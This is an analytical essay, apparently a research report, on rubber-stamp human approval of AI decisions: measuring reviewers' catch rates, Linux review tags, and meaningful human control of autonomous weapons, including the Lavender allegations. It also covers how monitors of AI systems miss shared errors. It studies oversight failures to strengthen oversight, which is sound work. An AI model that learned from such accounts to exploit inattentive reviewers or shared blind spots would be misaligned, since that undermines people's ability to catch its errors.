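How often errors appear can also affect how many a reviewer catches. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians each assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, and the researchers put serious errors into three of the six. That design is sensible for comparing two groups of physicians, but people who find errors in half of what they read have reason to stay alert. Their catch rate could be far higher than that of a reviewer who sees one error a week.

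An auditor should also count how many correct outputs the reviewer rejects, because someone who rejects everything catches every error. The insurer has to withdraw its seeded refusals before any letter goes out. Reviewers who know about the test may pay more attention than usual, which makes the measurement less accurate but possibly improves the reviewing.

Neely recommends that executives who rely on human oversight insert deliberate errors, measure how many their reviewers catch, and set thresholds at which the machine must hand the decision to a person. That seems right, although Smith's employer would probably have to give her more than 1.2 seconds per claim for the measurement to be useful.

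### What time and rejections can rule out

A very short approval time can rule out a review, because nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. But a reviewer who took longer may have been interrupted, by a phone call for example, so a long time is only weak evidence of review.

Elapsed time is an even worse indicator of review. At the software company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to approval and merging. Some of that was probably extra care, since these changes drew about 9% more human comments. But they went through no more rounds of revision, and He and colleagues attribute the delay mainly to work piling up in front of busy reviewers. If managers start rewarding long review times, reviewers can also just leave the window open. A log of which documents the reviewer opened would be only slightly harder to fake.

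Once the insurer has measured the software's error rate, it can use Smith's rejection rate to work out an upper limit on her catch rate, without seeding any errors. Suppose it pays independent doctors to read the full files for a random sample of the software's refusals, and they find that 10% are wrong. If Smith rejects 3% of refusals, she can't be catching more than 30% of the wrong ones, even if every rejection is right.

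A rejection rate that matches the error rate is weak evidence that Smith is reviewing cases, because she may be rejecting the wrong ones. For the same reason, the hospital researchers had experts judge individual overrides instead of relying on override rates. A better test is whether her rejection rate changes when the error rate does. If a software update doubles the error rate and Smith still rejects 3% of cases, she is probably not responding to their content.

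The audit is the weak point because the independent doctors may miss the same things as the software and Smith, especially if they work from the same incomplete record. The measured error rate would then be too low, and Smith's ceiling would appear higher than it is.

### Judging first and explaining afterwards

Another option is to make Smith record her own decision before she sees the software's. Her decision is then strong evidence that she examined the file, because she has no answer to copy. An auditor can also check how often she changes her decision after seeing the software's. If she always switches to agree with it, her approval adds nothing, even though she examined every file.

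Smith's queue contains only claims that the software has marked for refusal, so she could type "refuse" every time without reading the claims and always match the software. For the test to work, the insurer would have to mix in claims that the software has marked for payment.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer, a technique called cognitive forcing, has a mixed record of improving decisions. Neely reports that it did not improve physicians' performance in the *npj Digital Medicine* trial. In the final block, where the AI was always wrong, physicians who judged first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

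However, Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. Ghanem similarly argues that once a person has read the machine's verdict, their errors are no longer statistically independent of the machine's.

These findings can both be true. Less deference helps only if the reviewer's own judgement is sound, and in the trial's final block the researchers had tampered with the evidence the physicians were judging. Physicians who committed early may have become attached to a wrong answer. The groups were also small, so part of the gap could be chance. An insurer could still use the method to find out whether Smith examines her files, without expecting it to make her better at the job. The method would take nearly as much time as having her decide alone, so the insurer could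 probably use it on no more than a random sample of files.

A reviewer can also give evidence of review after approving. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for companies that use AI to do AI research. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and questions the people responsible for it, much as in an oral thesis examination. They must answer without help from an AI. The team as a whole has to show a thorough understanding of the design and of how the code behaves, and good familiarity with the findings. Nobody has to explain why the model behaves as it does, since the whole field understands that poorly. If the team fails, it must pause the work until it has fixed the problem, and after repeated failures the unit loses its authority to release anything.

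The proposal addresses what the approver understood, which logs cannot show. It suits large pieces of work better than the claims Smith handles, because asking her about a refusal from last month would mostly test her memory. It also tests understanding on the day of the audit, so an engineer who approved a change without reading it could study it the night before. Bodkin and colleagues would probably not mind, since they want people to understand the work and expect the prospect of an audit to encourage them to.

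### How Linux developers label their reviews

Few organisations will run all these tests, but any of them can record different kinds of approval under different names. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, have worked on this for almost two decades. Each patch (a proposed change) carries tags naming the people who handled it. In *RFC*, Corbet (2007) opened a discussion about a Reviewed-by tag, meant to document the oversight a patch had received. Developers already had a looser tag, Acked-by. According to a reply in the same discussion (*RFC*, 2007), it generally meant that the person didn't object to the idea but "may not have read beyond the changelog", the summary at the top of the patch.

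Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* now defines several tags.

| Tag | What it records |
|---|---|
| Reviewed-by | The person carried out a technical review, raised any concerns with the submitter, and knows of no issue that should keep the patch out |
| Tested-by | The person tested the patch successfully in some environment |
| Acked-by | The person accepts the patch, or sometimes only the part that affects their own code |
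| Cc | The person had a chance to comment and did not |

The Cc tag is the only tag that someone else may add without any action by the person it names, and it does not indicate that this person read anything. An organisation could use something similar to record that Smith received a batch of refusals.

Definitions have not settled the matter. Sang (2019), in *Keeping reviews meaningful*, complained that developers were using Acked-by and Reviewed-by almost interchangeably. He wanted reviewers to add a sentence on what they had checked and what they had not, such as "I can't say much about the media part, but the I2C part is proper". (I2C is a way of connecting chips.)

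Leon Romanovsky objected that the extra work would lead to fewer reviews, and that anyone who distrusted a stranger's tag would also distrust the stranger's sentence. Jan Kara added that people tend to underestimate how much they don't know, so a reviewer's own account of a review is always subjective. He said Ted Ts'o, who maintains one of the kernel's file systems, tends to ignore bare Reviewed-by tags from people whose reviews have not yet found bugs. In effect, Ts'o estimates each reviewer's catch rate from experience.

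Some review leaves no record. Geert Uytterhoeven said that many developers, himself included, skim patches on the mailing list and reply only if they see something wrong. A missing tag therefore doesn't mean that nobody looked, so a lack of review has to be recorded explicitly.

Linux kernel developers seem to have adopted part of Sang's idea. In January 2025 they clarified the difference between the two tags and introduced a suffix for Acked-by, according to the change history of the kernel documentation's *submitting patches*. Mauro Carvalho Chehab had suggested such a suffix in the 2019 discussion, to name the part of the code that an approval covers.

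The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* documentation requires a human submitter to review all AI-generated code and take responsibility for it. It also requires the submission to disclose when the AI's fix could not be built or tested.

Another tag, Assisted-by, was less successful. The kernel's developers had asked contributors to use it to name any AI model they had used. In July 2026 Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, proposed cutting it to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that the model's name was free advertising and added little. The next day Jeff Layton proposed dropping the requirement altogether, writing that not everyone followed it and that it wasn't clear why anyone wanted the information. Pinchart (2026), in *Documentation*, replied that the kernel's rules would still require contributors to disclose their use of such tools, and that the guidance should mention this. Anyone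 who adds a field to an approval record will probably also be asked why anyone wants the information, so it helps to know in advance who will read it.

### A record with separate fields

The insurer could replace "approved by J. Smith" with four fields. The table shows how they might look when Smith releases a batch of 60 refusals at 1.2 seconds each, and when she reviews a single file properly.

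| Field | Smith releases a batch | Smith reviews one file |
|---|---|---|
| Seen | J. Smith, batch of 60, screen open for 72 seconds | J. Smith, file open for six minutes |
| Examined | No | Yes, before seeing the software's answer |
| What was checked | Nothing | Doctor's notes, earlier blood tests, coverage policy |
| Not reviewed | The whole case, including medical necessity | Whether the clinic entered the right diagnosis code |

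An investigator who reads the entry for the single file can see where Smith did not look. The insurer's server can fill in "Seen" automatically and compare "What was checked" with the documents Smith opened. It can't confirm that she understood them, so the insurer would still need to plant errors to learn what share of them she catches.

Smith also needs to be able to answer "No" without getting into trouble. If the form won't let her continue until she says she examined the case, she will learn to say so even when she hasn't, much as doctors learned to pick "will monitor as recommended" to get past an alert. The insurer should set "Examined" to "No" by default and make Smith change it when she has read the file. If she clicks through a batch in a hurry, the record will still be accurate.

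## What makes human control meaningful rather than nominal?

A form with four fields can show how little Smith did, but not how much she would have to do to control the refusals, or whether the person in control has to be Smith. People who work on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input, have argued about both questions since 2013.

### A button and a light

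In March 2013 a British defence minister told Parliament that weapons "will always be under human control". But his ministry's doctrine, written two years earlier, said it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and that this could be legal. *Killer Robots* (2013), by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, pointed out the conflict. The organisation wanted the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks", a phrase it had coined.

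It set three minimum requirements. The operator needs information about the target area, why the system suggested this target, and what the weapon will do there. A person has to start the attack by a positive act. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack have to be accountable for the result.

Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo for diplomats later that year, gave the example people remember. Someone who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information, is part of the process but does not control the attack. Smith is in nearly the same position, with a screen instead of a light.

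The memo also discusses a weapon that nobody supervises when it strikes. A commander fires a sensor-fused shell over a chosen area, where it searches for something like the heat of a combat vehicle's engine and hits the first match. A tractor or a school bus could also match, because its engine is warm too. But if the area is small and the time short, the commander can know what else is there and decide whether the attack is lawful. Human control over this weapon comes almost entirely from limits that someone sets in advance.

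Article 36 wrote in the April paper that somebody always sets the parameters of a mission, and "that alone is clearly not sufficient". It wanted human judgement on each attack. However, one attack can include several targets, and Article 36 (2016) worried that armies would stretch the word "attack" until a single judgement covered a whole operation. Smith's batch of 60 refusals has the same problem, since she makes one decision and the log records 60.

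As the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" spread, people dropped the last three words. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that without them the phrase could mean control over a weapon system or over some of its functions. Veluwenkamp (2022) observes in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that the phrase has since spread well beyond weapons. Article 14 of the EU AI Act has a related requirement for human oversight of high-risk systems.

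### Tracking and tracing

Article 36 presented "meaningful human control" as a way to structure a debate and left others to define "meaningful." *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offered a definition with two necessary conditions, starting from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions.

They call the first condition tracking. A system meets it if its behaviour responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. This depends on how the system would have behaved if the facts had been different. Suppose a commander would call off a strike if children were at the target. The weapon tracks that reason only if it would detect the children and the strike would then stop. A strike that hits no children because none were there does not show that the weapon meets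 the condition.

A system can give right answers and still fail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It did well on its photographs, but it relied on the background. Most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf.

Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects, but need not be present when the system acts. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink.

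Tracing requires one person to understand both a system's limits and their own responsibility for its use, which is stricter than it looks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will take responsibility for its use. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets the condition, because each group has only half of what it requires.

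Neither condition requires a person to approve each case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, disagrees and holds that a human operator must decide on every attack close to the time it happens. They think control without such an operator is possible in principle. In 2018 they doubted that it was possible in practice on a messy battlefield, because the weapons of the time could not reliably tell a civilian from a fighter, and commanders might lack the training to understand the weapons.

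### Smith's click and a system nobody reviews

Insurance is a more forgiving setting in which to test the two conditions. Smith's two-second approval of a blood test refusal can be compared with a hypothetical system that the same insurer openly runs without review. The system refuses only a second bill for the same test on the same patient on the same day. Before launch, the claims director, A. Jones, had staff read 500 of its proposed refusals in full. They found that doctors sometimes have good reason to repeat certain tests within a day, so Jones excluded those tests and sends repeat bills for them to a person. She also set the number of successful appeals at which the system stops, and put her name to the arrangement. The refusal letters state that software made the decision and nobody reviewed it.

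| Question | Smith's two-second approval | Jones's duplicate-bill system |
|---|---|---|
| Would the result change if the relevant facts did? (tracking) | No. A good medical reason in the patient's file would make no difference, because neither the software nor Smith reads the file | Mostly. The facts that matter are on the bills, and the known exceptions go to a person |
| Does anyone understand what the system gets wrong? (tracing) | Perhaps its designers, but not Smith | Jones, from the 500 cases |
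| Does that same person expect to answer for it? (tracing) | Probably not. The designers can assume that Smith will | Yes |

Jones's system does better on every row, even though no human approves individual refusals. The comparison favors Jones's system, because spotting duplicates is much easier than judging medical necessity. If the insurer only removed Smith's click, the software would still ignore the medical file and still fail on tracking. Writing "not reviewed" on the letters would not give anyone control. Jones has control because she restricted the system to cases it can handle and found out where it fails.

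The label does affect tracing, though. "Approved by J. Smith" gives the software's designers and managers a reason to think that someone else is making the decision, which is how the programmers and commanders in the Delft example ended up with nobody in control. If the case is recorded as unreviewed, the designers can't assume that Smith will catch their mistakes, and someone upstream may take responsibility for them, although the label doesn't guarantee it.

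Tracking also leaves open whose reasons count. If the insurer's wish to save money counts, Smith's software may track it very well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people will disagree about this, and say that a system can be under meaningful human control while pursuing bad goals. For the blood test, the relevant reasons seem fairly clearly to be the patient's medical ones, at least where the insurer has promised to pay for medically necessary care.

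### Twenty seconds per target

*‘Lavender’* (2024), an April investigation by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, alleged that Israeli officers had approved the killing of people in Gaza in much the way that Smith approves refusals. It relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said they had worked with the Lavender system during the war that began in October 2023. Fortune (2024) noted that +972 had shared the accounts with the Guardian, so the two outlets' coverage does not draw on independent sets of witnesses.

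According to the officers, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, based on surveillance data and their resemblance to known militants. At its peak it marked 37,000 people as potential targets. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred and found that Lavender had been right in 90% of cases. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

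For suspected junior militants, the officer's only remaining check was that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks and a woman's name probably meant a mistake. One senior officer, "B.", said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The 20-second figure comes from him alone, while the investigation attributes the description of the male-only check to its sources more generally.

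If this account is right, the main defect was what the officers checked, rather than how little time they took. B. said that Lavender's most common mistake was to identify a man by a phone that he had since given to a son, a brother or a stranger. Checking only that the target is male would not catch a wrongly marked man, whether the officer took 20 seconds or 20 minutes. The 90% figure may not have held for long. B. said that on days when targets ran short the army attacked at a lower rating, and that a broader definition of a militant brought in police officers and civil defence workers.

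The Israeli army denies most of this. IDF (2024), a statement last updated in October 2026, calls the claim that its systems select targets autonomously "completely false". It describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, and says a person's presence in it can never be the sole basis for an attack. It says an analyst identifies each target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after weighing the expected harm to civilians. The IDF also told the Guardian that it does not use any AI system that tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist.

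That last denial is hard to reconcile with a presentation that Human Rights Watch (2024) examined. In February 2023, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology, but it could not document when or where the army used such tools. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, holds that nobody can fully check the claims unless the army opens its systems.

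Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds that the army's and the officers' accounts are partly consistent, and that they conflict over what happened after the machine's initial analysis of the data. Much of the army's statement describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did. The army could require an independent examination while officers checked only for a male voice, and a log of approvals would look the same whether or not they followed the rule.

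If the officers are right, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions suggest that someone did control these strikes. In their example, a commander knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway for military advantage. Both conditions hold, because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons, bad as they are, and its conduct traces to someone who understood it. The commander is culpable. Whoever authorised the use of Lavender's lists after seeing the 90% result would be in a similar position. The same would apply, to a lesser degree, to the officer who said he once added about 1,200 people to a tracking system "totally of my own accord" because attacks had slowed.

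B.'s approvals would identify neither of them. An investigator would have a much better starting point with an entry such as "marked by Lavender, sex checked, intelligence not examined" and the name of whoever had authorised that procedure.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States has avoided the phrase "meaningful human control". The Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023), instead calls for weapons designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

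"Meaningful" and "appropriate" probably differ less than the argument about them suggests. Article 36 preferred "meaningful" in 2016 because "appropriate" depends on context, but it conceded that either word stays vague until states define what it requires. The Australian Army Research Centre quotes another of its papers, which lists "appropriate" human judgement among terms for the same or a similar idea.

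The nouns, "judgement" and "control", differ more. The motor vehicle clerk, who had judgement but no power to make an exception, would meet a standard that required only judgement. Smith, who has control without judgement, would meet one that required only control.

The directive's sentence is also about what a design allows. Smith's software allows her to exercise judgement because she can open every file, so it would pass such a test even if she never opened one. The directive has other safeguards, including testing and senior-level review of certain new weapons, which resemble what Jones did with her duplicate bills. But they take place before anyone uses the weapon, so they give little assurance about what an operator does on a busy night.

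International talks have not settled the matter. Countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, ended a review conference in Geneva on 20 November 2026 without agreeing to start negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), an expert group will keep drafting rules until 2028 and will recommend whether to make them binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also names those two countries.

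### Is a bad signature better than none?

Someone could accept all of this and still want a person to sign for every strike, because even a signature given without real review takes time. The commander of Unit 8200, in a 2021 book that +972 quotes, complained of a "human bottleneck" in approving targets, but anyone who wants fewer strikes should welcome that delay. With a signature, investigators also know who approved the strike. Article 36 itself expected that inquiries into a bad outcome would usually start from the human decision to activate the weapon.

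Defenders of the signature could make more of the fact that it also creates witnesses. What the public knows about the 20-second approvals comes from B., who gave them. He agreed to be interviewed partly because he had come to think the policy of killing so many civilians also endangered Israelis. If the strikes had needed no approvals, fewer people would have been able to describe them, and fewer would have had them on their conscience.

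The argument from delay is the weakest of these. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 approvals take about 206 hours, so twenty officers sharing the work could finish in under eleven hours each. Reviews also tend to get shorter when they slow the work down. B. said that officers made fuller checks at first and dropped them once the system seemed to be right most of the time. An organisation that wants to slow a system down can cap the number of decisions per day or hold each one for a fixed period, without requiring anyone to sign for a review that did not happen.

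The usual objection to holding a signer answerable is that responsibility belongs with people who had knowledge and power, and a hurried signer may have had neither. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that criminal responsibility normally requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Blaming someone who lacked them is unfair, and a court may refuse to do it, so the signature may not make anyone answerable. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

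Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also use a case from moral philosophy. A captain tells Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, or all of them will die. Jim chooses the victim, but responsibility traces to the captain, who created the situation. A reviewer with a quota of several thousand files is in a much milder version of Jim's position.

This reply protects people like Jim, but not the captain. Commanders who decide that 20 seconds is enough, or managers who set a reviewer's quota, had knowledge and power when they chose those conditions. They can't plead that nobody could have examined the cases properly, any more than the drunk driver can plead drunkenness. A signature might even help identify them, if an investigator who finds B.'s name goes on to ask who told him to check only for a man.

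The signers also aren't always as helpless as the reply assumes. B. knew about the 10% error rate and that his check would miss it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people who operate a system have a duty to find out whether it lets them do what they ought to do. A pilot should check this before take-off, and may be to blame for a collision that the cockpit systems later make unavoidable. Smith may not understand the software on her first morning, but by the end of the week she knows what she can and can't learn about a patient in two seconds. If she keeps clicking, she bears some responsibility, though less than the person who set the pace.

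So there is a case for keeping a named person in the process, as a witness and as a starting point for an inquiry. That person can serve both purposes without being recorded as having "approved" anything. A record that Smith released the refusals unread would be enough, provided it also named the manager who set her pace, so that an investigator would know whom to question after her.

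## When does a nominal approval distort a risk estimate?

Managers use approval logs to decide whether to pay for more protection against errors. That decision depends on how many errors they think the reviewers already stop.

### How much loss gets past a reviewer

A simple estimate needs three numbers. Let *e* be the share of the software's outputs that are wrong, *L* the loss when a wrong output takes effect, and *d* the reviewer's catch rate. The reviewer stops a share *d* of the errors and lets the rest through, so the expected loss per case is

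*e*(1 − *d*)*L*

If nobody reviews, the catch rate *d* is zero and the expected loss is *eL*. Managers who read "not reviewed" will correctly set *d* to zero, but those who read "approved" have to guess it. The distortion is the gap between their guess and the true catch rate.

A distortion matters only if it changes a decision. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which one AI model checked financial briefs that another had drafted. The checker's prompt gave 27 minutes as the time needed to look up every line and ten hours (600 minutes) as the time lost if it missed an error. A full check therefore saves time on average only if the chance of an error is above 27/600, or 4.5%. A checker who believes the chance is 1% when it is really 4% is off by a factor of four, but is still right to skip the check. If the true chance is 20%, skipping the check because of the same belief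 wastes an average of 93 minutes per brief.

### A check that costs €20

A company that bears its own losses is a better example here than Smith's employer. When an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a $350 blood test, the patient bears the loss, so the insurer's managers might change nothing even if they knew the true error rate. Suppose instead that a company's software pays suppliers' invoices, 1% of the payments are wrong, and each wrong payment costs the company €10,000. Without review, the expected loss is €100 per payment.

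As an illustration, suppose a clerk clicks to approve each payment and catches 13.6% of the wrong ones, but the managers believe the clerk catches 90%. The company could buy an automated check that catches 89%. The 13.6% and 89% are the rates at which Anthropic's testers and its software stopped dangerous commands. Nobody has measured those rates for payments, and the other figures are invented. The example also assumes that the click costs nothing and that the clerk and the automated check miss errors independently.

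The managers think €10 of loss per payment remains after the clerk's review, so they expect the automated check to save 89% of that, or €8.90. If the check costs €20 per payment, they turn it down, and the company goes on losing €86.40 per payment. If the company had logged the payments as "paid automatically, not reviewed", the managers would have estimated a loss of €100 per payment and expected the check to save €89. They would have bought it, and the total would have been €31 per payment, with €11 in remaining losses and €20 for the check.

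The result depends on the price of the check:

| Price of the check | Total per payment if the log says "approved" | Total per payment if the log says "not reviewed" |
|---|---|---|
| €5 | €14.50 (managers buy the check) | €16 (managers buy it) |
| €20 | €86.40 (managers turn it down) | €31 (managers buy it) |
| €80 | €86.40 (managers turn it down) | €91 (managers buy it) |
| €95 | €86.40 (managers turn it down) | €100 (managers turn it down) |

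Recording a nominal approval is worse than admitting no one reviewed when the check costs between €8.90 and €75.40. Below €8.90, the managers buy the check whatever the log records, and the clerk catches a few errors that the check misses. Above €75.40, the check costs more than it saves compared with a free click, so the misled managers do slightly better by turning it down.

The harm disappears if the managers know the clerk's true catch rate. They would then see that the check saves €76.90 on top of the click, and they would buy it for €20. The total would be €29.50, slightly less than €31. So the damage comes from the managers' false belief about the click, which the company could correct by planting errors among real cases, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends.

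More generally, let *a* be the automated check's catch rate and *b* the catch rate managers believe the clerk has. The nominal approval does harm when the check costs more than *a*(1 − *b*)*eL* but less than (*a* − *d*)*eL*. Such prices exist only if the clerk's actual catch rate, *d*, is less than *ab*, which is about 80% here. A fairly good reviewer can therefore cause the same problem. If the clerk caught 70% of errors and the managers believed 90%, they would wrongly turn down a check priced between €8.90 and €19. If the clerk caught 13.6% and they believed 20%, the harmful prices would be only those between €71.20 and €75.40.

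A manager could plausibly believe in a 90% catch rate. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), British guidance by the Process Safety Leadership Group, does not let a site assume that an ordinary alarm and the operator who responds to it fail less than one time in ten, so the highest catch rate a site may claim for them is 90%. A manager could easily apply that figure to a clerk who has much less time and information than the guidance expects an operator to have.

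### Two operators and a fuel tank

The guidance followed an explosion in December 2005 at Buncefield, an English fuel depot, where a petrol tank overflowed and the vapour ignited. Regulators asked companies with similar tanks to work out how reliable their overfill protection had to be. The companies used layer of protection analysis, a method that combines how often something goes wrong with the chance that each safeguard fails.

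Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, describe a study in which one operator read a tank's level from a gauge and a second confirmed it by dipping the tank. The company gave each operator a one in 1,000 chance of error, multiplied the two probabilities, and got one in a million. They object that operators who work together at the same site probably don't err independently. They also consider one in 1,000 optimistic even for a single operator, and the company had no evidence for that figure.

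Suppose the company fills the tank 50 times a year. An error rate of one in a million means one undetected misreading every 20,000 years. If the second operator adds nothing, it is one every 20 years. The true rate was presumably somewhere in between, since the second operator did dip the tank. The company gave his check far too much credit when calculating how much protection the tank needed, even though the check was more than a nominal approval. Chambers and Pearson report that many other studies took credit for cross-checks that were informal or did not meet the guidance's criteria.

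Those criteria are a useful test for approvals. A company may take credit for a cross-check only if its procedures formally require the check, the check is independent and effective, and the company keeps auditable records of it. A nominal approval can easily meet the procedure and record requirements, which are also the easiest to confirm from paperwork, but it is not effective and often not independent.

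*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* also asks analysts to explain how the checker could spot an error that the first person missed. If both rely on the same faulty information, the check has no benefit. Smith sees the same diagnosis codes as the software, so her approval would earn no credit for catching errors in those codes. Under the guidance, analysts who are in doubt should claim no risk reduction, which in effect treats an unproven approval as a record of no review.

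That rule can make a company spend too much on protection. If the invoice company gave its clerk no credit, it would pay up to €89 per payment for an automated check that saves only €76.90 on top of the click, so it could overpay by up to €12.10. But if it assumed a 90% catch rate, it could lose up to €66.50 per payment compared with an open record. Giving the clerk no credit is therefore much safer when nobody has measured the catch rate.

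### When the reviewer misses what the software misses

The company with the fuel tank wrongly multiplied two error rates as if they were independent. The same mistake can occur in the loss formula, because a reviewer may be worst at finding the errors that the software makes most often.

Suppose half the company's invoices are routine and half are unusual. The software gets 0.2% of the routine payments and 1.8% of the unusual ones wrong, which averages 1%. A reviewer misses 20% of errors in routine invoices and 80% in unusual ones, which averages 50%. Nine in ten of the software's errors are in unusual invoices, where the reviewer misses most of them, so 0.74% of all payments are wrong and get through, for an average loss of €74 per payment. Multiplying the two averages gives only 0.5% and €50.

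Ghanem's general rule is that the share of cases in which an error escapes equals the software's average error rate times the reviewer's average miss rate, plus their covariance, which measures how far the software's errors and the reviewer's misses rise together. Here the covariance is 0.24 percentage points. The *d* in the loss formula must be the catch rate on the software's own errors, which is 26% in this example, not 50%.

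Shared misses are common because some cases are hard for everyone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance.

Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure how much doctors' errors overlap with an AI model's before using the model as a second check. In their worked example, a hospital tests both on 1,000 cases. The doctors get 9.5% wrong and the model 7.5%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases. The hospital finds that both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many.

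Measuring the overlap in errors accurately takes many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital reject a model unless an audit shows that the overlap is no more than 1.2 times what chance predicts. At the error rates in their example, a pair whose errors were independent would pass that test in only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000.

Managers who can't measure how often two checkers miss the same errors can still put limits on it. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) applies a classical result to AI models that check other models, and the arithmetic also holds for people. The share of errors that both checkers miss can't exceed the lower of their individual miss rates. It is also at least the product of those rates, unless each checker tends to catch what the other misses.

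For the clerk and the automated check, those limits are 11% and 9.5%, so the overlap barely affects the total. In Anthropic's study, 10.4% of the dangerous commands got past both the testers and the software. At that overlap, adding the clerk to the automated check saves the company about €0.57 per payment, compared with €1.50 if their misses were independent.

The limits are much wider for managers who believe that the clerk catches 90% of errors. They know that the automated check misses 11%, so they would estimate that the two together miss anywhere from 1.1% to 10%. The check could then be worth anything from nothing to €8.90. A manager who knows about shared misses but not about the clerk's true catch rate might turn down a check priced at €5 that he would have bought using the simpler calculation.

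Reviewers probably miss more of the problems that the software misses once they have seen its answer. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on questions such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, and took the most common answer among three people for each question. Without help, these groups were right on 62.5% of all questions, but on only 36.7% of those the model had got wrong. When people saw up to three candidate answers from the model, overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, but accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong fell to 20.6%.

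A manager who tracked overall accuracy would have seen almost no change, even though the catch rate fell by nearly half. With the invoice company's figures, that fall would raise the remaining loss from €63.30 to €79.40 per payment. Shi and colleagues did not design the comparison to establish cause, so something other than the model's answers may explain part of the fall.

A second check can also make the first one worse. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) reports a simulation in which 82 nurses gave medicines with errors planted among them. Nurses working alone caught 66.3% of the errors. Pairs caught 77.7%, but would have caught 88.6% if the second nurse had caught the same share of the errors the first one missed. Part of the shortfall seems to come from nurses relying on each other. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26% more errors when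 they checked alone than when they checked first, knowing a colleague would follow.

The error rate *e* may therefore depend on whether people trust the review. If the invoice company's engineers test their software less carefully because a clerk approves every payment, more payments will be wrong. A rise in the error rate from 1% to 1.16% is enough to cancel out everything the clerk catches.

### Audits that skip reviewed cases

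A false belief about the catch rate should be easy to correct. The company could thoroughly check 1,000 approved payments. About one will be wrong if the clerk catches 90% of errors, and about nine if the clerk catches 13.6%. The company doesn't need to know the software's error rate or the clerk's catch rate, because the share of approved payments that are wrong already reflects both.

Auditors have limited time, and they sensibly spend more of it where they expect more errors. CAQ (2014), an alert from the Center for Audit Quality, an American accounting body, notes that auditors of company accounts must obtain more persuasive evidence when they judge the risk to be higher. An approved payment seems less risky than one that nobody reviewed. If auditors skip approved payments for that reason, they never collect the evidence that would show how little the approval means.

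Financial auditors who rely on a company's controls when assessing risk must also test those controls, which helps guard against this distortion. A company's own quality team may have no such rule.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), which simulates AI tools that flag possible errors in US food assistance payments, illustrates why someone should look at cases that seem safe. Even an AI that flags every error it can detect will miss other kinds, some of which staff can find by also reviewing unflagged cases. When the simulated AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to the target, and adding ordinary review raised that number to 25. An "approved" label can affect auditors much like a missing flag, because both make a case seem safe to skip.

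The invoice company would gain a great deal from an audit. Auditing 1,000 approved payments at €50 each would cost €50,000, while its managers' false belief costs €5.69 million a year, assuming 100,000 payments and a price of €20 for the automated check. The belief may cost more if the company uses the approvals to train its software.

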